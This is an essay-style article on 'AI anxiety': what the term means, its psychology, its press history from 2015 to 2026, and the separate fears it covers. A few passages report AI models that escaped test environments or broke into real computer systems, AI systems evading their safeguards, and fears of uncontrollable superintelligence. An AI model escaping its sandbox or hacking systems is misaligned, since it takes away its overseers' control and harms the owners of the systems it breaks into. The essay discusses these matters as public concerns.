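# AI anxiety: what the public fear of advanced AI consists of and where it comes from

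## What "AI anxiety" means

AI anxiety is unease about artificial intelligence and its effects. Journalists have used the phrase since about 2015, and psychologists have written questionnaires to measure the feeling. It covers worries that have little in common except the technology. Some people expect AI to take their job. Others no longer trust what they see on a screen, or dislike how much companies can find out about them, and some think that machines may one day kill everyone. The Australian doctor Grant Blashki (2026) describes it in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* as a cluster of concerns that vary with a person's stage of life, work, values and technical knowledge.

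"Advanced AI" is just as loose a term. It can mean systems that already exist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and agents go further: a user gives them a goal and they carry out the steps, searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages. It can also mean superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about when or whether anyone will. People who say that AI frightens them may have either in mind, or something more humdrum, like the software that helps a bank or a welfare office decide on an application. (The phrase "AI anxiety" also turns up as a name for anxious-sounding text that chatbots produce, which is a separate subject.)

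### Fear, anxiety, worry and concern

Psychologists usually separate fear from anxiety by time. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance*, a review of five anxiety disorders, describes fear as a reaction to an immediate threat, with a pounding heart, sweating and an urge to escape. Anxiety is about future threats and is more diffuse, with worry, avoidance and tense muscles. By that standard, very little of what people call fear of AI is fear. A woman feels fear when she answers the phone and hears a cloned copy of her son's voice begging for money, and anxiety if she wonders a week later whether she can trust any call.

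The line between fear and anxiety is not firm. *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach* finds little evidence that people use the word "anxiety" consistently; many say "afraid" or "worry" when they describe the same state. The paper also calls the evidence that fear and anxiety differ in experience, behaviour, body and brain unclear. So someone who tells a pollster that AI makes them afraid could be feeling either one. Because almost all the feared harm from AI lies in the future, it is more useful to distinguish the two by their object than by when the harm would happen. Fear has a definite object that the person sees as dangerous, while anxiety anticipates a harm that is uncertain or ill defined. Someone with a clear picture of how a superintelligence might kill people can then fear it, however far off it is, while someone with a vague sense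 that everything is changing too fast is anxious.

Worry is the thinking part of anxiety. *Mental Contrasting of a Negative Future with a Positive Reality* distinguishes it from the bodily part, which includes tension and sweating. Concern need not involve any feeling. A person can care about the ozone layer, and vote and spend accordingly, without feeling anxious. Pollsters often ask people how concerned they are about AI, and writers then report the answers as anxiety.

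In *The Anxious Mind*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth (2019) describes anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a threat and distinguishes several varieties. He most values practical anxiety, the unease of a person who faces a hard choice and does not know what to do, which pushes that person to reflect and gather information. In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) apply the idea to climate change and find that eco-anxiety takes at least three forms. Existential anxiety responds to the size of the threat. Social anxiety concerns what other people will think, as when an activist dreads coming across as preachy. Practical anxiety concerns decisions, such as whether to have children.

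All three forms have counterparts with AI. One person lies awake worrying about human extinction, a student fears that classmates will think less of her for using a chatbot or for refusing to, and a translator wonders whether to retrain. Each of them could say they have AI anxiety, but advice that helped the translator would probably be useless to the person worried about extinction.

### Where ordinary worry ends

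AI anxiety is not a diagnosis listed in the DSM-5-TR, the manual that American psychiatrists use, or in the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Even "anxiety disorder" is a class of conditions, as CIPSRT, a Canadian institute for research on the mental health of public safety workers, points out. Clinicians diagnose a specific one, such as panic disorder, social phobia or generalized anxiety disorder.

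An anxiety disorder differs from ordinary worry in degree. Clinicians look for anxiety that is far out of proportion to the actual threat, persists (typically for about six months in adults), and disrupts a person's life. Generalized anxiety disorder involves uncontrollable worry about possible harm to oneself or loved ones. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* identifies it as the most likely outcome when worry about the climate becomes debilitating. Someone with debilitating worry about AI would presumably receive the same diagnosis, rather than a separate one for AI anxiety.

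One of these criteria is hard to apply to AI. Someone with a phobia of house spiders can agree with everyone else that the spiders are harmless, but people disagree about how large the threat from AI is, and a clinic is not the place to settle that. Therapists therefore do better to ask how the worry affects a person's daily life. Jenny Matthews, one of two therapists in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), calls concern about AI reasonable and asks when it starts "consuming day-to-day" life. Blashki's patient had no panic attacks and did not describe clinical anxiety, but Blashki heard a persistent unease that he thinks many people share.

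Two therapists told CBS News that more of their clients now feel anxious about AI. Their accounts are useful evidence about one practice, but they don't show how many people have become ill. Research on climate anxiety suggests caution about assuming that many have. Kurth and Pihkala note that popular media often depict climate anxiety as paralysing, but the studies they review find that only a small share of people reach clinical or otherwise high levels.

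### A mood, a score and a verdict

Outside the clinic, writers use "AI anxiety" in three ways. The first is for a public mood, as in "AI anxiety has grown among people under thirty," a claim that a good poll can support or undermine. The second is for a score on a particular questionnaire, as in "Teachers with higher AI anxiety were less willing to try the software." The third is to dismiss an argument, as in "All this talk of machines wiping us out is just AI anxiety." Here the speaker is claiming that the argument rests on a feeling rather than a reason. The scholars Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio similarly use the term for a fear that they trace to confusion about what AI is.

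The score can mislead even when nobody misuses it. Kurth and Pihkala discuss a study that measured "eco-anxiety" by adding up seven feelings, including nervousness, guilt, shame and distress. They argue that this combines at least three different responses: a defensive one to an uncertain threat, a self-critical one that makes people want to make amends, and a grieving one that can make them withdraw. A high total could come from any of the three. A questionnaire about AI can have the same problem if it mixes, say, dislike of learning new software with dread of the future.

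It is easy to switch between uses of "AI anxiety" without noticing. Suppose a columnist reports a poll in which half the public is uneasy about AI, then cites a study in which people with higher AI anxiety scores knew less about computers, and concludes that the researchers who warn of catastrophe should calm down and learn how the technology works. She treats all three as "AI anxiety", but the poll and the study's questionnaire measured different things, and neither was about the researchers, who may know a great deal about computers and may not be anxious at all.

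A CBS News piece opens with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and who said that AI would be "smart enough to kill us." It then reports that more young adults are "more concerned than excited" about AI than in 2022, and presents this as growing worry. It ends with a grounding exercise in which an anxious person names five things they can see, four they can feel, and so on down to one they can taste. The exercise is sensible advice and may calm a distressed viewer, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon is right. By the end, the piece treats Coxon's claim about the world only as something that upsets people.

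### Cause, fit and usefulness

Much confusion about AI anxiety goes away if one asks three separate questions about any fear: what caused it, whether it fits the thing feared, and whether it helps the person act.

Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimmer with a shark alongside. Fear presents the shark as dangerous, and it is, so the fear fits. The fear would still fit if it came entirely from a film the swimmer saw as a boy and made him thrash about when he should swim steadily to the boat. The film would be a poor guide to sharks and the fear would do him harm, but the shark would still be dangerous.

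The cause of his fear still matters in one way. If the film would have scared him whether or not sharks were dangerous, his fear is no evidence that they are. He or somebody else would have to study sharks to find out.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes whether an emotion fits from whether the evidence warrants it. If the shark is a realistic replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control, the swimmer's fear does not fit, but it is a reasonable mistake because his evidence warrants it. An emotion can also be useful without fitting, as when a customer who has lost his receipt gets a refund by raging at a blameless clerk.

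Anxiety is harder to assess than fear of a present danger because it concerns something that may never happen. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, the philosopher James Fritz starts from what he calls the Simple View, that anxiety about an outcome fits whenever the outcome would be bad and the person's evidence leaves open whether it will occur. He tests this with a lottery in which your name is on one of a thousand slips of paper. If someone draws it, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety is plainly fitting at those odds, and it still seems fitting at one in a hundred thousand. Fritz argues that anxiety does not fit a possibility so exotic that one can rationally believe it won't happen, such as being murdered by Bigfoot tonight.

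If Fritz is right, the bar for some fitting anxiety about AI is low. A person need not think a catastrophe is probable, only that it is a possibility to take seriously, like a car accident and unlike Bigfoot. Most of the disagreement is then about how strong the anxiety should be. An emotion of the right kind can still be too strong or too weak for its object. Fritz argues, for example, that someone's response is too weak if he learns of a serious chance of ecological disaster and feels only what he would feel if his niece might stub her toe.

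Kurth sets a stricter condition. As Fritz reports it, anxiety is fitting only if the person also has reason to assess the threat further and to take steps to reduce their exposure to it. This could matter for a citizen who can do nothing about superintelligence. Her anxiety is fitting on the Simple View but may not be on Kurth's, unless finding out more or voting counts as a step. Fritz doubts the extra condition, and one of his own cases suggests why. A surgeon has just finished operating on someone you love, and you will hear the result in five minutes. The result is already fixed and you can do nothing while you wait, so anxiety is no use to you, but it still seems entirely fitting.

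From cases like this, Fritz concludes that almost nobody could feel all the anxiety that fits their situation without making themselves miserable. He argues that anxiety is useful mainly where a person can affect the bad outcome or something connected with it. An investor cannot prevent a market crash but can spread her savings, and the translator cannot halt machine translation but can learn a second trade. Kurth and Pihkala are more hopeful about what anxiety does for people. They cite experiments in which people read news stories that challenged their views on immigration and other contentious topics. Readers who became anxious looked for more information, and with a more open mind, while readers who became angry looked for less and kept mostly to sources that agreed with them. Kurth and Pihkala concede that intense anxiety can also leave people hopeless or make them avoid the problem,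 so it would be rash to say in general that AI anxiety helps or hurts.

### Three hard cases

A call-centre worker who calmly expects to lose her job to a chatbot next year does not have AI anxiety, because she feels no unease. A survey that asked whether AI threatens her job would probably still count her among the worried. If she regards the loss as settled, the Simple View implies that anxiety would be the wrong emotion, since anxiety requires uncertainty. Sadness or anger might fit better. Whether her forecast is correct depends on her employer and the software, and her calm is not evidence either way.

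A researcher might put the chance of human extinction from AI at ten per cent and still sleep well. Some people suspect that such a researcher doesn't really believe the estimate, since believing it would surely be frightening. Kurth's work lends the suspicion some support. He holds that anxiety can be part of caring, and his example is Nelson Mandela, who agonised over neglecting his family for the struggle against apartheid. Kurth thinks we would admire Mandela less if he had felt no such unease. Fritz disagrees, following the philosopher Nicolas Bommarito. He argues that if someone injected you with a drug that removed all anxiety while you waited for news of someone's operation, you would not care less about the patient.

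Fritz seems to be right, at least about the researcher. One may say that the researcher's calm doesn't fit his beliefs, or that it is good for him, but neither remark bears on whether his ten per cent estimate is correct. Calling the estimate AI anxiety gets his state of mind wrong, and even if he did lie awake worrying, the estimate would still need checking against his reasons for it.

*Anxiety* (Guest, 2026) is harder to classify. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist who works in the Netherlands, published the essay on 2 August 2026. She writes that she has cried and lost sleep countless times over AI's spread through academic life, not over superintelligence. She describes universities that sell out to technology companies, colleagues who do not seem to mind, and systems that she thinks destroy both teaching and the making of knowledge. She also objects to military uses of AI and calls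 the whole enterprise fascist. She notes that anxiety, unlike stress, usually outlasts its cause, but because AI is "ever present", she cannot tell which she has.

Guest's distress is AI anxiety by the definition at the start, since it is unease about AI and its effects. But she also writes of betrayal and anger, and of anxiety, fear and depression mixed together. Kurth and Pihkala would probably want to separate these emotions, because anger at colleagues and grief for an institution are about what has already happened, while anxiety is about what may happen. Whether her distress is fitting depends on what these tools do to students and scholarship, so it could be just as fitting if superintelligence were impossible.

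## How the press has used the term since 2015

Newspapers wrote about the fear before they had a settled name for it. In December 2013 Matt Miller, a columnist at the Washington Post, admitted he was obsessed with "runaway" AI, meaning self-improving machines that people can no longer control or understand. In *Artificial intelligence*, Miller (2013) asked whether humanity was building the machines that would destroy it, and admitted that the question made him sound like a crank. In United Nations University's *Worried About AI?*, the psychologist Sanae Okamoto notes that people were already using similar terms in the 1980s, including "computerphobia", "computer anxiety" and "technostress".

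### Superintelligence in the news, 2014–15

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that true AI could be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and that careless development might end in human extinction. It became a New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promoted it on Twitter, and Bill Gates recommended it and said he could not understand people who saw no problem. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) observed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex." Another researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the whole debate was really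 about religion.

Only the Mars remark is about AI, and it means that the danger is too far off to think about now. Etzioni and Lanier were diagnosing the people who worry, and "AI anxiety" would soon be used the same way.

Khatchadourian also complained that headlines offered readers either doom or a reprieve from it. In a joint op-ed, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists called AI "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity." CNBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking," left out the potential benefit and the other three scientists.

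The Washington Post reporter Joel Achenbach (2015) gave the phrase "AI anxiety" its first prominent headline in *The A.I Anxiety*, published on 27 December, but he did not claim to have coined it. He wrote that nobody could attend a technology conference any longer without someone bringing up "A.I. anxiety", so people were presumably already using the term. He meant the fear of a runaway superintelligence, shared by Bostrom, Hawking, Gates, Musk and those they had alarmed.

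The Week soon published a long excerpt from Achenbach's article as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. The headline attributed the worry to scientists instead, but of the three people named in the line below it, Hawking, Gates and Musk, only Hawking was a scientist. Achenbach had reported that most full-time AI researchers thought the fears were premature.

He himself was mostly sceptical. The machines were "not on the verge of taking over," he wrote, and he detected "perhaps a whiff of hysteria." He thought the fear had spread as much because of media relations as because of technology. He reported that in April 2014 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark hosted 33 people at his home to discuss technological threats to humanity's existence, and they decided to found the Future of Life Institute. It had no paid staff, but Tegmark recruited the actors Morgan Freeman and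 Alan Alda to its board, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI under control, and Tegmark organised the op-ed that Hawking signed. This explains why so many people heard about the danger in 2015. It doesn't show whether the danger is real, since people would need to publicise a real danger too.

Achenbach's second reason for doubt was the state of the technology. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told him that the moment when machines surpass people "rarely comes up" in her work. She pointed out that self-driving cars needed precise maps and struggled with heavy traffic, rain, snow and other drivers' hand gestures. This was better evidence than Etzioni's diagnosis because it was about machines. But it described the technology of 2015, so anyone who relies on it has to recheck it every few years.

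He then proposed a more immediate worry, which he called "superstupidity." Modern societies depend on complex systems, such as deepwater oil wells and nuclear reactors, that fail in ways nobody predicts. Often no single person understands how such a system works or what it is doing at a given moment. If the system can also act by itself, a small error can become a disaster before anyone steps in. His example was the 2010 "flash crash," when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points within minutes, partly because of automated high-speed trading, and then rebounded. Boris Katz, another MIT researcher, told him that people give machines too much power and poorly thought-out rules, so a machine will sometimes do the wrong thing, "but not because it wants to kill you."

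Superstupidity is a sensible thing to worry about, but it is a poor replacement for the worry about superintelligence, since people can prepare for both. The two dangers are also more alike than Achenbach's contrast suggests. In one of the thought experiments he takes from Bostrom, engineers tell a superintelligent machine to make people smile, and it puts electrodes in their faces. Like Katz's machines, it has no goal of killing anyone and is following a rule that nobody thought through. It differs from them mainly in how much it can do.

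Bostrom, as Achenbach portrays him, is an unlikely example of AI anxiety. He describes his scenarios "calmly", a word Achenbach uses more than once, and says it would be a tragedy if superintelligence were never developed.

Readers took opposite messages from the article. On 28 December an anonymous contributor to *The AI Anxiety*, a Slashdot discussion page for technology enthusiasts, praised the Post for keeping "a level head" and quoted the line about hysteria. Two weeks later a blog on ethics in psychology excerpted the passage in which Achenbach says some of the most serious thinkers on Earth wonder whether people still control their inventions.

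The phrase entered scholarship in 2017, when Johnson and Verdicchio published a journal article titled "AI Anxiety." Achenbach had left some room for the fear to be justified, but Johnson and Verdicchio used his phrase for a fear they considered mistaken.

### "AI-nxiety" and the wave after ChatGPT

Within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anxiety about AI had a new name, "AI-nxiety." The word appeared in the 2023 edition of the "Predictionary," a yearly list of made-up words that Day One Agency, a New York advertising agency, expects to define the months ahead. Josh Rosenberg, the agency's chief executive, confirms in USC Annenberg's *Turning AI-nxiety into creative action* (2023) that his firm coined the word at the beginning of that year. Okamoto, writing in July 2023, credited only "a marketing agency."

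The trade journalist Addison Capper, in *Suffering with 'AI-nxiety'?*, printed the full definition: unease about what AI will do to human creativity, and foreboding about whether a person or a machine made the thing one is looking at. The definition no longer includes superintelligence, and it refers to jobs only by implication. Fast Company's *If you're worried about ChatGPT and annoyed by quiet quitting* reports that more than a dozen of the agency's creative staff think up the words in brainstorming meetings. Its writer, Christopher Zara, found "AI-nxiety" hard to argue with, and mentioned lawsuits over how companies train AI models and fears that skilled work would become obsolete. The same Predictionary offered "trendflation" for the growing number of mass-manufactured trends with less and less meaning, a description that could also apply to "AI-nxiety". The term may have been a good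 guess about the public mood, but the marketing people who made it hadn't measured anything.

Rosenberg soon put the word to commercial use in an essay that offers communications professionals three principles for working with AI despite the unease, illustrated with campaigns for Heinz ketchup, a cruise line and American football. Okamoto's article uses AI-nxiety more broadly, to cover careers, privacy, personal safety, fake videos and disinformation that divides populations, most of which Day One had not mentioned. By May 2024, Day One was also getting credit for the plain phrase "AI anxiety". *AI Anxiety* (2024), a page from the staffing firm Creative Circle, defines the phrase in Day One's words and names the agency. Day One invented the pun, but Achenbach had used the plain phrase seven years earlier.

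The press also began applying the term to different people. In 2015 it described famous men who gave opinions about the future. Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, from 2023, applies it to Kat Lyons, a background artist in Los Angeles who has worked on *Futurama* and fears having to go back to waiting tables. Marvel and Disney had just used an AI-generated title sequence for the series *Secret Invasion*. Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, told the magazine that clients of all ages brought up AI, including concerns about data privacy, job loss, cheating by students, and the possibility that humans would become obsolete.

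Scientific American called the feeling logical and, unlike many later articles, examined what it was about. A new study had asked 256 people and three language models to think of imaginative uses for a box, a rope, a pencil and a candle. The models scored higher on average, but the best human ideas narrowly beat the models' best. Simone Grassini, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that AI can do creative jobs. The volunteers had earned about $2.50 each and had little reason to try hard, and the models might have copied answers from their training text. His cautions weaken the headlines about machines being more creative than people. They would reassure Lyons less, because a studio that is content with a cheap imitation can still replace an artist with one.

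The phrase then came to refer to worries about work and skills. According to *AI anxiety*, a page by the software company SAS, the consultancy EY called its poll of 1,000 American employees the "AI Anxiety in Business Survey". Futurism filed *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* under the heading "AI Anxiety". In it, the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan describes hearing people ask where they fit now and what they can offer that AI can't. These questions can also trouble people whose jobs are secure.

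Headlines in this period could be as loose as CNBC's had been. In January 2026 Fortune ran a headline claiming that AI anxiety was so widespread that "veteran Microsoft researchers are having panic attacks" over making themselves obsolete. The article, *AI anxiety is so widespread* (Barry, 2026), is by Patrick Barry, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, and it mentions one Microsoft researcher, Chris Brockett. Brockett came across a program that could do what he had spent decades learning to do, and he ended up in hospital, convinced he was having a heart attack. Barry found the story in a book that he dates to 2022. Fortune's headline therefore presented one researcher's experience from 2022 or earlier as something happening to several researchers now, and Barry doesn't say that Brockett built the program that frightened him.

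Barry's own evidence comes from the workshops he runs for law firms, government agencies and nonprofits, where accomplished professionals wonder whether the economy will have a place for them. He also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who once said that being good at writing code was part of his identity and that there was "something a bit threatening" about systems that would do it better. Barry takes the feeling seriously, then tries to reassure. He repeats the labour economist David Autor's idea that the future is a design problem rather than a forecast, and tells his students that nobody is hopelessly behind. Autor's remark gives governments and firms a good reason to act, but it is less useful to a law student, who cannot redesign the labour market.

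In financial news, "AI anxiety" can also mean investors' worries about share prices. Some fear that AI companies will never earn enough to justify the price of their shares. Others fear that AI will ruin older firms whose shares they own. The first group fears that AI will disappoint, which is close to the opposite of what Lyons or Bostrom had in mind. A headline about AI anxiety on Wall Street is therefore not evidence that the public is more afraid of the technology.

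### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. TechSpot covered his resignation the next day in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes his most widely shared sentence, in which he said that "the people building AI" sincerely expect that it may kill everyone before 2030. One of the posts drew more than 125 million views.

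Coxon seems to have expected the reply that Achenbach had made to Tegmark, that the alarm was partly publicity. He wrote that his warning was no marketing stunt, and that executives who spoke in measured terms to the press told him privately that they were afraid. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, and that staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, which makes it likelier that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. He also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead it to do.

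His most quoted sentence refers to "the people building AI", which is broader than the rest of his thread. In the same thread, he said that many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. Taken together, the posts describe what he heard at Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Their time frames differ slightly, since Coxon's end of the decade is 2030 and Hubinger's next decade runs to 2036.

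Hubinger's figure then circulated without his name. The Argentine news site Infobae, retelling a Washington Post article about therapists, mentions a viral post by an Anthropic researcher who put the probability above 10 per cent, but leaves out the ten-year limit. Anyone who had followed the news that week would probably think of Coxon, but the wording is Hubinger's, and the Coxon posts that newspapers quoted contain no percentage. The difference matters because Hubinger works on the safety problem itself and is still at the company, so nobody can attribute his estimate to a grievance against a former employer. The estimate is still one man's judgement, and his reply, as reported, includes no reasoning for it.

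News reporters mostly did not call any of this anxiety. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presented Coxon as the latest in a series of "increasingly dire warnings from within the industry." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gave Hubinger's admission about the missing plan nearly as much prominence as the resignation. One reason to take the warnings as more than anxiety was that both companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models escaped a test environment or broke into real computer systems. Coxon called such events "warning shots" and told CNN that hacking was about the worst current models could do.

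In 2015 the alarm came mainly from a philosopher, a physicist and some rich men, and Achenbach could set most full-time AI researchers against them. In 2026 some of it came from people who build the systems. Counting people on each side doesn't settle the matter in either case, because Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had co-written Tegmark's 2015 op-ed, and two employees of one company in 2026 do not speak for a profession.

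### AI in the consulting room

Within weeks, the press was using the word "anxiety" again, this time in articles about therapists. CBS News reported Coxon's warning, then Amodei's remark that the probability of something bad was very low if companies built AI the right way and very high if they built it the wrong way. It then turned to viewers who felt weighed down by these "grim forecasts." The people it interviewed were mostly worried about other things. One student disliked how much society and his own classmates relied on AI, and another named privacy. Justin Matthews, one of the two therapists in the report, attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty about jobs.

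Therapists quoted by The Washington Post described a similar mixture, according to Infobae. When Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, started posting videos, some followers insisted that she was computer-generated. This flattered her until she found companies that sell digital doubles of real people and realised that somebody could fake her so well that she might believe the video herself. Thea Gallagher, a psychologist at New York University, sees people who are afraid of scams and deepfakes. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association stressed that people who lose a job can lose their sense of purpose as well as their income. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's yearly AI Index, said that most distress about AI concerns the present. Only Hubinger, whom the article does not name, warned of extinction.

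Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen "an existential threat like this" in her career. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the mood to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is badly wrong and that acting would be futile. Both comments appear in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, published on 6 October 2026, where Theara Coleman also predicts, without giving figures, that the number of clients with these fears will "rise exponentially."

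"Existential" has two meanings in these articles. In writing about AI risk, an existential threat could end humanity, while therapists usually mean a threat to a person's sense that life has a point. The psychologist Yuxin Sun told the Times that clients' existential dread often stems from "having lost control and any sense of meaning." Sun means clients' control over their own lives, whereas Coxon, who used the phrase "out of control" to the Wall Street Journal, was talking about machines. Some of Thompson's clients may fear the same thing as Coxon, but the published quotations do not show it.

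Figures about AI and therapy also need careful reading. Furbay's *Real therapists cite dangers of AI counseling* reports an American Psychological Association survey in which three-quarters of psychologists said that patients discuss AI in their sessions. This figure doesn't measure AI anxiety, because it would include patients who enjoy talking to ChatGPT. Furbay's subject is patients who use chatbots for diagnosis or in place of a counsellor. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) carries the headline that one American in four is anxious about AI. That finding comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, and the Seattle broadcaster published it together with the company's coping tips.

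### What the coping advice assumes

Achenbach raised a different worry for his readers and didn't help them with the one they already had. Since 2023, almost everyone who has written about AI anxiety has given advice on coping with it. Okamoto gives four tips and Creative Circle gives five. Scientific American, Blashki, KIRO 7, CBS, and the therapists in the Post and the Times also give advice.

Much of the advice would be good whether AI is dangerous or harmless, such as sleeping, exercising, going outdoors, seeing friends and reading less news. Foose suggests tidying the garage to regain a sense of being able to do something. Writers who offer only such tips can leave open whether Hubinger is right without doing harm.

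Other tips assume that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, which is true of only some people. Okamoto suggests unfamiliarity as a possible cause and reminds readers that they already use Siri and Netflix. Wright recommends trying the free versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Either suggestion may well help a person who finds the technology mysterious, although Wright concedes that even the developers sometimes don't know how it works. Neither could help Hubinger, whose job is to study Claude.

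In the CBS report, Justin Matthews advises against researching AI out of fear, but encourages anyone who wants to know "how it can improve your life." A therapist has reason to say this, because anxious people often check for danger compulsively and feel worse for it. As a general rule, though, it would leave people knowing the benefits of AI and little about the hazards. It would also rule out the open-minded searching that Kurth and Pihkala valued in anxious readers. Jenny Matthews tells people to put their energy into what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information." This is kind advice for a worried client, but a government could not use the same standard, because undeniable information about a catastrophe may not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

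Other tips assume that the danger is at least partly real and that the anxious person can do something about it. Lyons felt more secure after getting involved with the Animation Guild, a union. Alvord talks with clients about learning new skills or following the progress of regulation. In the Psychology Today article that Coleman cites, therapists learn to separate clients' goals from their values, because machines may plausibly take over some of the professional goals.

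Bindu Sivasankaran Nair, a management consultant writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, is unusual in addressing employers and governments as well as individuals. She notes that AI anxiety has no universally accepted definition and lists its causes, from lost jobs and deepfakes to AI systems that evade their safeguards. She advises individuals to limit their exposure to frightening headlines, firms to retrain their staff, and governments to set safety standards. She says she aims to reduce anxiety by making the transition predictable. Effective safety standards would also reduce the danger, but ineffective ones could calm the public just as well if they looked reassuring.

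## The separate fears the term covers

Blashki's first advice to worried patients is to name the worry, because "AI" is too broad a word to be much help. He finds that anxiety usually eases once a concern is specific enough to act on. Eight fears recur in the research and the press. People fear losing work, losing their sense of worth, failing to keep up and becoming dependent on AI. They also fear fakes, surveillance and a loss of control that could end in extinction, and they dislike having no say over how fast everything changes.

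### Work, worth and keeping up

Some people fear that an employer or client will give their job to software, usually within months or a few years. The loss would fall on the worker and anyone who lives on the wages. Another way to earn a living would relieve the fear, and savings or a long notice period would help. A forecast of overall job growth helps much less, because the new jobs may go to other people. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students rated their stress about AI and their careers at an average of 4.54 out of 7, a little above the midpoint of 4. Two undergraduates told the interviewers that they worried about graduating without an internship. Another student thought that AI might eliminate jobs at first and then lead companies to hire more people as productivity rose.

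The fear of losing one's worth is about a skill rather than a wage, and it can begin the day a program matches that skill, as it did for Brockett. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two ways AI threatens doctors' sense of who they are. It may outperform them at tasks they have mastered or limit their discretion. Medical students feel the threat more strongly than established practitioners. Money does little to relieve this fear, but finding worth in something other than the skill may help. The fear often accompanies the fear of losing a wage. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* identifies shock, loss of trust and an identity crisis among the problems of people who had already lost their jobs.

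People who fear falling behind doubt they can learn fast enough. They already work extra hours and feel incompetent. Researchers have long studied this as "technostress", the strain of working with new technology. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of software professionals, separates the difficulty of learning a tool from the uncertainty caused by tools that keep changing. Training helps with the difficulty, but the uncertainty eases only if the tools change more slowly or employers stop expecting people to keep up.

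### Fakes, surveillance and dependence

The fear of fakes is a fear of people using AI to lie, which is already happening. Blashki mentions advertisements in Australia in which a fake version of a leading diabetes specialist promoted unproven supplements and discouraged proper treatment. The victims are the specialist and any patients who believe the advertisements. Individuals can protect themselves to some extent, for example by ringing a relative back on a known number before sending money, but they also need platforms to remove fakes and police to catch scammers.

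Surveillance also has people behind it, mostly companies, employers and governments. Blashki separates the collection of personal data from the "Big Brother" worry that opaque systems will help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. He thinks people fear a decision that nobody can explain or challenge more than a wrong one. Jo (2026), a psychiatrist in South Korea, groups privacy, bias and opacity together in *Artificial intelligence anxiety* because all three take away a person's sense of predictability and control. People can refuse to type personal details into a chatbot, but they can't opt out of a bank's software, so relief depends on laws and a right to appeal.

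People who fear dependence worry about what their own use of AI will do to them over several years. A student who asks a chatbot for every first draft may lose the ability to write one. The harm falls on users, who can avoid most of it by using AI less, unless a school or employer requires it. This is the only one of the eight fears that an AI can cause while being helpful and otherwise harmless.

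### Extinction and the pace of change

Coxon and Hubinger fear that people will build AI systems they can't correct or stop. The harm would fall on everyone, including people who never use a computer, and they put it within years or a decade or so. Easing this fear would require good evidence that developers can control such systems, or an agreement not to build them. Jo's "loss-of-control anxiety" is about opaque systems running people's lives, so it belongs with the fear of surveillance.

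Blashki thinks most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse day to day, but that the fear surfaces when a strange story is in the news. His example is Moltbook, a social network marketed for AI agents, whose odd exchanges prompted talk of machines taking over. The documented failure was a security hole that exposed private messages and more than a million credentials. This is a reason to worry about careless companies, but it is fairly weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

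The last fear is that AI is changing people's world quickly and that nobody consulted them. The Conversation compares this with young people's climate anxiety, since humans caused both changes and many people feel that both are getting out of their control. Blashki adds the worry that a handful of companies and countries will hold most of the power. This fear is the closest to anxiety in the strict sense because it isn't about a particular harm. A fast learner with a safe job can feel it as strongly as someone who is struggling to keep up. Training would not relieve it, but having a say through a vote, a union or a genuine consultation might.

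### Where the fears pull apart

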